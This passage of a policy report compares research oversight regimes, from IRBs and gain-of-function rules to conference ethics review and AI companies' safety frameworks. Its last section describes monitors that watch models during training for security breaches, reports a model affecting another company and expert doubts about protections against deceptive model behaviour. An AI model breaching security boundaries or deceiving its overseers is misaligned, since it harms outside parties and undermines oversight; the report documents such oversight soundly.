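The National Commission, whose comment on IRBs later became the long-range effects clause, also considered this episode. Congress had asked it for a separate study of the social implications of new biomedical research. In the version that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published as *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979), the commission wrote that the wide concern over recombinant DNA had been "almost totally unforeseen", even by the scientists closest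 to it. The commission had consulted a panel of 121 people and surveyed 1,679 adults. Both groups thought some of the fears had been exaggerated, and neither showed much support for a moratorium on biomedical research.

The commission recommended a national advisory body that would anticipate the effects of new research and encourage public debate about them, but "not itself decide issues". So the commissioners who told IRBs to disregard the long-range effects of knowledge did want somebody to think about those effects before a technology spread. The two recommendations may have been parts of one plan, but this is another inference about why the clause exists, because the study does not mention IRBs.

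Recombinant DNA was an easier problem than IVF in one important respect, because scientists could test whether a bacterium survived outside the laboratory, while no experiment could settle the moral status of an embryo. The main fear about recombinant DNA was of an accident, which is a harm from the conduct of research. Rules that worked for accidents might work less well for findings that someone could misuse years later.

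NIH's guidelines outlasted the controversy by decades. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk research.

### The pause in pathogen research, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is uncontroversial. The dispute is over experiments that might make a virus deadlier or help it spread between people, because the altered virus could escape and because a hostile reader could copy the method. The second danger makes such work dual-use research, meaning its results could readily be used for both good and harm.

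In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts how a federal advisory board first recommended that the journals remove details useful to an attacker. In March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the other.

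Thirty-nine flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February 2013 HHS introduced a special review for proposals to make H5N1 spread between mammals through the air. NIH could not fund the work unless reviewers at the department confirmed, among other things, that the resulting virus could arise naturally and that no safer experiment could answer the same question.

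Then, in 2014, federal laboratories had a series of accidents. Workers shipped live anthrax that was supposed to be dead, others found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and a supposedly harmless flu culture turned out to contain H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but in October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

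The pause had no set end date and was to last until the government had completed a "robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. That process included two international symposia, a contractor's risk assessment of about a thousand pages, and a long report from the advisory board. NIH did not lift the pause until December 19, 2017, more than three years after it began.

The pause was less severe than the block on IVF because the head of a funding agency could let a project continue if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the government had paused 21 projects and later funded 10 of them as exceptions, as reported in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function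 Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives a slightly different count for the start of the pause, when one NIH institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions.

These were small numbers for a national funding agency, but the pause disrupted the laboratories involved. In *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, the virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka said his team had used a system without live virus to look for mutations that help bird flu copy itself in mammalian cells, but had been unable to test them on the virus itself. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work had been left in limbo and that much time had been spent justifying research. He added that nobody could know whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field.

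### Why critics say both too much and too little

The policy that ended the pause sent proposals involving enhanced potential pandemic pathogens to a review group at HHS. The group had eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks and whether the work was ethical. HHS was the only department to set up such a process.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *High Risk Research* (2026) says that by July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects to HHS for review. HHS agreed to fund three after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and it did not fund the fourth. In the same period, NIH was supporting 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year involving agents on the government's dual-use list. Most of those may have involved no attempt to make the agent more dangerous, so four referrals are not obviously too few.

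The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) complained that the review panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them. Its main example was bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH funded that research through an American organization and never sent it to the panel.

The Wuhan dispute was about whether the wording of the rules covered the research. Researchers took spike proteins, which viruses use to enter cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into another bat coronavirus. The resulting viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics said that the 2014 pause should have covered this work and that the HHS group should have reviewed it later. Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly decided that neither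 policy applied. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know obtained emails about NIH's 2016 vetting of the work. Its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes staff who worried that the work needed closer scrutiny but relied on assumptions instead of checking further.

If that account is right, the weak point was the decision about which proposals to refer. A review group can be strict about the four proposals it receives, but it has no influence over the ones that NIH staff don't send it.

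A more favorable explanation for the low number is that some researchers probably changed their proposals to avoid departmental review. GAO describes how a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute would tell researchers that part of their proposal needed this review. They could accept the review, remove that part or submit something else. If some removed it, the review requirement changed research that the HHS group never saw, although nobody counted how often this happened or what the researchers gave up.

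The criteria also drew objections. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubted the test of whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. He argued that only the dangerous experiment can show with certainty whether one particular strain can easily evolve to spread between ferrets. A researcher could therefore always pass the test by asking a narrow enough question. GAO's account fits his worry. In two of the four reviews, the HHS group suggested ways to reduce the risk or increase the benefit, but concluded that no less risky method would do.

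Whether the delays were worthwhile depends partly on what the research achieves, and experts disagree about that. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the publications GAO examined identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such work. One expert was convinced that COVID-19 had come from it, and another considered a laboratory accident possible.

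The two complaints are compatible, because a government can stop some harmless experiments and miss some dangerous ones in the same few years. The 2014 pause stopped work before anyone had judged the individual projects, and officials later decided that nearly half of them should continue. The system that replaced it relied on staff to spot the dangerous proposals, and they referred hardly any for further review.

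### The policy of 2024 and its replacement

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a single policy, due to take effect a year later, for dual-use research and for pathogens that researchers had made more capable of causing a pandemic. Epstein criticized it for dropping a safeguard he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, which barred researchers from building a pandemic virus that was unlikely to arise naturally. Such a virus would pose a risk only because someone had made it, so learning to defend against it would bring little benefit.

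The 2024 policy barely had time to operate. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff saw it, describe it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded". On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH ended support for some projects abroad, and in June it suspended the other projects that met the order's definition of such research.

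The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. To fall under the ban, an experiment must meet two conditions:

- it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or helping it resist a vaccine;
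- it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", which include harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment.

The earlier dual-use policies applied to a fixed list of agents (15 in 2012), whereas the new one can apply to any biological agent. It also counts information that could cause harm as a possible consequence of research. This is nearly the opposite of the long-range effects clause, although the same university may have both kinds of committee.

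The researcher must first state in writing whether a proposal is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function work. If so, the researcher and a university committee of at least five specialists assess its risks and benefits. A new national review body then advises the funding agency, which should take no more than 90 days if practicable, or 30 in an expedited case. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers declared safe, which directly addresses the complaint about work not being referred for review. A researcher who fails to recognize and report dangerous results can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

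The ban has revived the complaint that oversight stops too much research. The American Society for Microbiology, quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, said the policy defines its categories so broadly that it will hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather have the government pay for safer facilities and better training. The policy does allow officials to weigh an experiment's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its dangers, but a cautious university may not want to rely on that provision when a mistake could cost it years of funding.

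Other gaps support the opposite complaint. The ban does not cover organizations that use only private money, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. Universities that take federal money must report their privately funded gain-of-function work, but the policy only encourages everyone else to follow its procedures. Purely computational research is also generally exempt, even if it designs new forms of a biological agent, until somebody proposes to make one.

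The policy also repeats part of the arrangement that blocked IVF research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that flagged projects remain paused until agencies have issued guidance and the national review body exists. Agencies had 90 days to create the body, until October 18, and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, until November 17. A project that NIH suspended in June 2025 would have waited about seventeen months even if agencies met both deadlines. The policy does not provide for another reviewer if the body is late, and its fast track for emergencies depends on the same body.

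The wait will probably be shorter than the thirteen years for IVF, because the government has published deadlines and says it wants the body to work. But HEW's officials also set up a working board, and their successors lost interest in it. A rule that sent overdue proposals to a named official would prevent projects from staying suspended just because nobody had appointed the reviewers.

### Germany's advisory committees

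Germany relies mostly on advice rather than prohibition. In 2014 the German Research Foundation, the country's main public funder of research, and the national academy, the Leopoldina, recommended that institutions set up ethics committees for security-relevant research, meaning work in any field that produces results others could directly misuse to do serious harm. A researcher worried about a project can ask the local committee for an opinion. The committee may suggest changes to the experiment or to what the researcher publishes, or advise against the project.

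In Germany, a negative opinion does not by itself stop the work. The researcher remains responsible for deciding whether to proceed, subject to ordinary laws on matters such as dangerous pathogens and exports. The constitution protects freedom of research, which makes a stronger system difficult. The German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, nevertheless proposed in 2014 legally requiring researchers to consult a national commission before starting the most worrying biological research, but parliament has not enacted this requirement.

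An advisory committee cannot halt a field by failing to meet, since researchers can go ahead without its opinion. For the same reason, it may never hear about the work that most needs attention. A worried virologist will probably ask for advice, but one who is confident of being right, or who expects a negative answer, has less reason to. A low number of negative opinions would therefore be weak evidence that little dangerous research was going on.

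The cases differ in what set off a review, what the reviewers could do and how long they could take:

| Case | Trigger | Power | Time limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRB review | A covered study on people | Approve, require changes or refuse | None in the Common Rule | Few refusals, many changes, occasional delays of years |
| Ethics Advisory Board | A request for federal money for human IVF research | Advice, without which the department could not fund the work | None | No board after 1980; Congress removed the requirement in 1993 |
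| Recombinant DNA guidelines | NIH support for work with recombinant DNA | Ban an experiment or set safety conditions | None, but NIH could revise the rules | Strict in 1976; most experiments exempt or lightly regulated by the early 1980s |
| Gain-of-function pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Stop new funding, with exceptions for urgent need | Until the government adopted a new policy | 21 projects paused, 10 later funded as exceptions; lifted after three years |
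| HHS review from 2017 | A referral from the funding agency | Advise whether to fund, and with what changes | None | Four referrals by July 2025: three funded after changes, one not funded |
| Federal policy of July 2026 | Possible dangerous gain-of-function work with federal money | Advice from a national body before funding; a ban on work judged dangerous | 90 days where practicable, 30 if expedited | Flagged projects suspended until the body and agency guidance exist |
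| German committees | Usually a researcher's own request | Advice only | No national limit | A researcher may proceed despite a negative opinion, if no other law forbids the work |

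## Can reviewers foresee harms and change the research?

Stanford's review, which comes before funding, has led some researchers to change their plans. Ethics review at AI conferences comes after the work is finished, and most authors who resubmit elsewhere do not change the research itself. No study appears to show that either kind of review has prevented a downstream harm.

### How the Stanford review works

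The ESR began in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Applicants submit a statement of about a page with their proposal. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives the instructions, suggests that researchers describe each risk, state a principle that people in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a design that applies the principle. In one example, the risk is that governments or employers might use a new sensing technique for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the researchers commit to a system that runs on the user's device and keeps the data there.

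The ESR's founders added the principle and the commitment after the first rounds. According to Bernstein and colleagues, early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

HAI first judges the academic merit of the proposals and forwards only those it wants to fund to the panel. At least two panelists read each one, write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the scores to help decide which proposals the whole panel should discuss, and the researchers never see them. After the panel meets, it clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond. All applicants get the comments without the panelists' names. The chairs handle any further exchange, so that professors do not have to criticize their colleagues openly.

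The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* web page. Researchers put their replies and any new commitments in writing, the panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

### What changed at Stanford

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It asked for a response on all six large proposals and on ten of the small ones, and went back to three of those ten more than once. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several.

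A record without refusals could mean that the coaching worked or that the panel accepted weak promises. The cases Bernstein and colleagues describe suggest some of each. One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present. The panel also pointed out that software rewarded for keeping students engaged might focus on the students least likely to drop out. The team replied that it planned to study this problem as part of its research, and promised to work with experts on fairness in education.

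Another team proposed a device to measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. In its first statement, the team promised to take privacy seriously but gave no details. Its reply to the panel covered protecting the study's data but not what might happen once a company sold the device. The panel finally accepted the team's promise that every paper from the project would explain the design's privacy protections and why they mattered. These explanations might influence other engineers, but a company that wanted to monitor its staff could build the device without the protections.

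Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards. Of the respondents, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 37 to 77 percent. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37 percent of those whose proposals had passed without a response would do so only if required.

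In interviews about the review's influence, only four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed. One engineering team had planned to study well-being in buildings and reorganized the project around privacy, and another researcher changed how the project worked with local experts. Six said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's advice might have helped if the data had not already been collected.

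Bernstein and colleagues did not measure what the researchers thought or did about ethics before the review, and some had applied to the program because it included an ethics review. They also did not compare the projects with similar unreviewed ones, so a team that reported a change might have made it anyway. Even a change that the review did cause is not evidence that the review prevented harm. To know whether the tutoring team's commitment saved any teachers' jobs, someone would have to find out what schools would have done with a tutor designed to work alone.

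Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that by November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million in research funds. The submission describes several cases and the risks that came up, but does not report how many proposals the panel sent back or refused, or how many researchers changed their plans. The ESR's web page cites only the first-year evaluation, and nobody seems to have published another in 2025 or 2026.

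### Impact statements and ethics flags at NeurIPS

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, reached many more researchers by requiring authors to include a section on the broader impact of their work on society, both good and bad.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the statements in all 1,898 papers that the conference published. They averaged 169 words and ranged from "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model. About a tenth of the papers effectively opted out. The share was a quarter among theory papers, which the conference had said could opt out. Judging by word counts, authors wrote more about benefits than about harms.

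Researchers had little reason to put more effort into their impact statements, since NeurIPS had said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Abuhamad and Rheault's *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (2020) surveyed researchers who had submitted papers. More than 75 percent thought the statements had no effect on the decision, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge them. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist on which authors report, among other things, whether they discussed possible negative effects on society.

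In 2020, NeurIPS also began letting technical reviewers flag papers for ethical concerns. That year it sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that NeurIPS rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic data. It is unclear how much ethics contributed to the four rejections, because *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) says that NeurIPS could not reject a paper on ethical grounds alone until 2021.

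Flagging papers for ethics review helps only if reviewers flag the right ones. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which two separate committees reviewed the same 882 submissions. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other's flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the reviewers agreed more than chance would predict, but whether a paper got an ethics review still depended mostly on who read it.

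Across the whole conference that year, reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. Judging from Bengio and colleagues' figures, when two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper, both found no ethical issue about 35 percent of the time, and they disagreed about 26 percent of the time. Some technical reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented. The organizers also had to search the submissions for keywords to find papers that nobody had flagged, including some that used data sets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons.

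The problem continued in 2022. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022) found no apparent ethical issue in at least 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers, and again had to search for papers that reviewers had missed. In 2023 reviewers flagged 3.77 percent of submissions, down from 4.37 percent, and NeurIPS (2023) saw the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. A small drop in such an unreliable measure is weak evidence of that, though it may be true.

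Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS still only advise. According to the conference's call for reviewers (NeurIPS, 2026), the technical committee alone decides which papers to accept, and in rare cases it may reject a paper for gross violations of the ethics code.

### What authors do after an ethics flag

Another large AI conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) could therefore follow flagged papers after the original reviewers no longer had a say in them.

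Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498. The yearly number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, read the 601 most likely matches, and kept 446 that were clearly the same project. For each one, they found the ethics concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions.

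In the results below, "procedures" means matters such as consent, oversight, and data access or release. "Methods" means the data, models, evaluations or experimental design.

| Change related to the flagged concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
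| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Only 76 of the 446 resubmissions (17 percent) changed the research itself. Some of their authors added safety evaluations or removed identifying details, and others obtained consent or had an ethics board review the work.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, but some made concessions that did not appear in the next version of the paper. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so an author could reasonably hope that reviewers at the next conference would not mention it.

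Nishi and colleagues invited 25 people to be interviewed, and the three authors who agreed may not be typical. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip. The third accepted several of the reviewers' criticisms as fair, but dealt with the main one by cutting the disputed part and rewriting the introduction for computer scientists.

The study could easily understate the effect of flags. Someone who abandoned a project because of a flag would not appear among the resubmissions. Nishi and colleagues found no later version of about three-quarters of the rejected and withdrawn papers. They also left out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, some of which may have been accepted because the authors fixed the problem.

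It could also overstate the effect. Researchers often improve their methods between conferences, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how often similar changes happen anyway. Some of the 76 may have added a safety evaluation because a technical reviewer wanted more experiments.

Review has not necessarily failed when a paper goes unchanged. If reviewers at ICLR flag as many harmless papers as reviewers at NeurIPS did in 2021, many authors were right to change nothing. Changes in wording can also be worthwhile, since a clear warning about a model's limits may stop someone from using it in a hospital. But many of the changes to research that Nishi and colleagues list, such as obtaining consent and removing identifiers, protect the people whose data the researchers used, so probably fewer than 76 authors reduced a downstream harm.

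### Why researchers struggle to describe harms

Many researchers do not distinguish downstream harm from the risks that an IRB reviews. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, interviewed 25 computing researchers with experience at technology companies. All but two confused the effects of their findings on society with research integrity or the welfare of the people they studied. When asked about harm to society, one described protecting participants' privacy. Some ESR applicants made the same mistake, and 14 of the first 35 seed statements discussed risks that an IRB reviews.

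Something similar happened when a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their work, including risks to society. Prunkl and colleagues report that none of the applicants mentioned future effects on society and that most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields.

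Industry researchers also often do not know where their work ends up. Some told Deng and colleagues that confidentiality agreements kept them from learning whether a product team had adopted it. Others knew a team had adopted their work but had no influence over how it was used. Many concluded that the product team should worry about the harms. But product teams did not always wait for advice. One researcher published the limitations of an image-description model only after colleagues had built it into a product to meet a quarterly goal.

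Some researchers foresee harms but don't raise them. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software for images had thought about how people might misuse it, especially users under 18, but did not want to be "a buzz killer" when the manager was excited. Another said that layoffs of colleagues who worked on AI ethics had discouraged people from raising such concerns. A reviewer who relies on the researcher's own statement may never hear about these harms, even when the researcher has foreseen them.

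Better questions can help researchers foresee harms. A computational biologist first told Deng and colleagues that the only danger was someone making a biological weapon, which the government would surely notice. While working through a draft questionnaire, the biologist identified ways people could misuse the research by accident. But sixteen of the 25 participants said they started thinking about a conference's impact statement only when the deadline was close, which leaves little time to consider such harms.

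Reviewers can also think of risks that applicants do not mention. ESR panelists did so on 26 of the 35 seed proposals, although this does not show that they picked the right risks. Many of the concerns are very common. Stanford HAI reported that bias came up in 80 percent of its projects, deliberate misuse in 61 percent and worsening inequality in 60 percent. A funder cannot tell from concerns this common which proposal most needs attention.

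The most specific success in the ESR's record involved a project to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. The researchers realized from an example in the statement's instructions that someone could use their program to design poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and to monitor who used it. The panel thought this too little for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back to the ESR for help. In response, the ESR developed a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers and the panel had identified a plausible danger early, but neither yet had an adequate way to prevent it.

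### Nobody has checked the predictions

The AAUP objects that nobody can forecast how people will use knowledge, while the ESR hopes to make more risks foreseeable. Researchers could test both positions by comparing the harms that researchers or reviewers predicted with those that later occurred. No such study seems to exist for the ESR, NeurIPS or ICLR. The published analyses record which risks people mention or how their papers change.

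The NeurIPS statements of 2020 would be a good first test of whether researchers can foresee harms. Ashurst and colleagues released all 1,898 as a public data set, and people have had six years to use or misuse the research. Someone could pick the papers that others built on most, record what happened, and check whether the authors had predicted it. Many statements would be too vague to score, because a warning that a method "may raise privacy concerns" is almost impossible to prove wrong.

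Scoring the ESR's predictions would be harder, because if a team fixes a problem in response to a panelist's warning, the harm may never occur and the warning will look like a false alarm. A fair test would have to include similar projects that nobody reviewed, or at least separate the warnings researchers acted on from those they ignored.

Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue more generally that approval before a study starts cannot deal with every ethical question and that institutions should also review finished research. For societal effects, this would also show reviewers which of their fears had been justified. At present, a panelist who overlooks a serious risk or worries about a trivial one may never find out.

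### Timing and leverage

A conference reviewer who asks for different data may be asking the team to repeat the study, and the team can submit the paper elsewhere instead. Nishi and colleagues therefore suggest that conferences require a short ethics submission early in a project. They also want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags in confidence, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the concerns remain.

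The 58 percent of Stanford researchers who reported an influence and the 17 percent of ICLR resubmissions that changed the research are not directly comparable, because the first figure is self-reported and the second comes from outsiders comparing two versions of a paper. A closer match is the 4 of 16 Stanford interviewees who could name a concrete change, and that quarter is not far above 17 percent. These numbers are small, and the Stanford applicants may have been unusually interested in ethics, so the evidence that earlier review changes more research is suggestive at best. The stronger reason to expect it is practical, because a plan is easier to change than a finished experiment.

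Early review also has a drawback, because nobody knows at the proposal stage which ideas will work or what they will be good for. Reviewers of a finished paper can examine the model or data set and decide whether its release needs limits. They also have influence over the authors, who are still waiting for a decision. NeurIPS attached ethical conditions to eight papers in 2021 and eventually accepted all eight. Such conditions suit problems that authors can fix in a few weeks, such as missing documentation or a data set they should not share. NeurIPS rejected another paper that year because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

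The ESR also loses its leverage once HAI releases the money. Its founders planned to ask for a short update in each project's annual report, but they have published nothing on whether researchers kept their commitments. The ICLR authors who dropped their concessions after a rejection give reason to check. For the tutoring project, checking would mean finding out whether the finished system is still designed for use with a teacher in the room.

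## How frontier AI research is reviewed now

The leading AI companies review their models for dangerous capabilities, increasingly before release. They have published much less about how they review research. Their safety policies don't require a team with an idea for a more efficient training method to ask anyone whether to pursue it. The law mostly leaves that choice to the company, and few funders ask about it.

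### Safety frameworks cover models more than projects

A safety framework is a developer's published policy tying safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. Unlike IRBs, reviewers who apply these frameworks count downstream harm. If a model could help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, that counts against it.

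Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. Under this policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release goes ahead. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

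The reports cover every publicly released model. They also cover an internal model if it poses much greater risks than earlier ones or if Anthropic uses it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that such a model is riskier, so it can start using the model before publishing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes an internal review that takes place before staff start using a model.

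According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It narrowed this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. In any other situation, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

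The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

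Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Before the company releases a model that has reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels", staff must make a written case that they have reduced the risk to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind also comes closest of the three to reviewing projects, because its internal Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and collaborations against Google's AI principles. But the company does not publish the council's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the council has ever stopped a project or how often it asks for changes.

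| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A regular risk report, or a model much riskier than earlier ones | A model that may reach the High or Critical level | A model that reaches a critical capability level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's internal governance bodies |
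| What the company may hold back | Release, internal use or further development, with a firm promise to delay in two situations | Release at High; development at Critical until safeguards suffice | Release, and large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research |
| Published review of single research projects | None | None | A council exists, but its decisions are not public |

### Safeguards during training

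OpenAI had to apply its Critical level in the summer of 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. In a separate incident, OpenAI's models had affected another AI company, Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Many other experiments with Astra stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure computers.

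OpenAI also began to monitor much more of its research. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

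These safeguards apply to research long before release, and OpenAI accepted real delays for them. They mainly protect against harm from how the research is conducted, such as a model in training breaking into someone else's computers. A training run that finished without incident would pass these safeguards, however much the resulting model might disrupt the labor market.

The framework already required a model at the High level to have protections against deceptive or unpredictable behavior when OpenAI's own researchers rely on it widely. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put these protections in place for GPT-5.6. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which a model could use tools.

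### Thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

All three frameworks have a threshold for AI that does AI research. This threshold is the closest each framework comes to reviewing capability-advancing research, which is research intended or likely to make AI systems able to do more. The companies worry that a model that improves its successor could start a cycle too fast for anyone to supervise.

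A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for months. Google DeepMind has one level for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and another for models that can, at a similar cost, replace any of its teams working on better algorithms.

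Anthropic's threshold also has two parts. A model meets it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

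Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. To count the pace of progress as doubled, Anthropic would want to see an 81-fold gain in one year, equal to two normal years combined. Making every researcher twice as productive would probably not be enough, since research also needs computing power and time for experiments.

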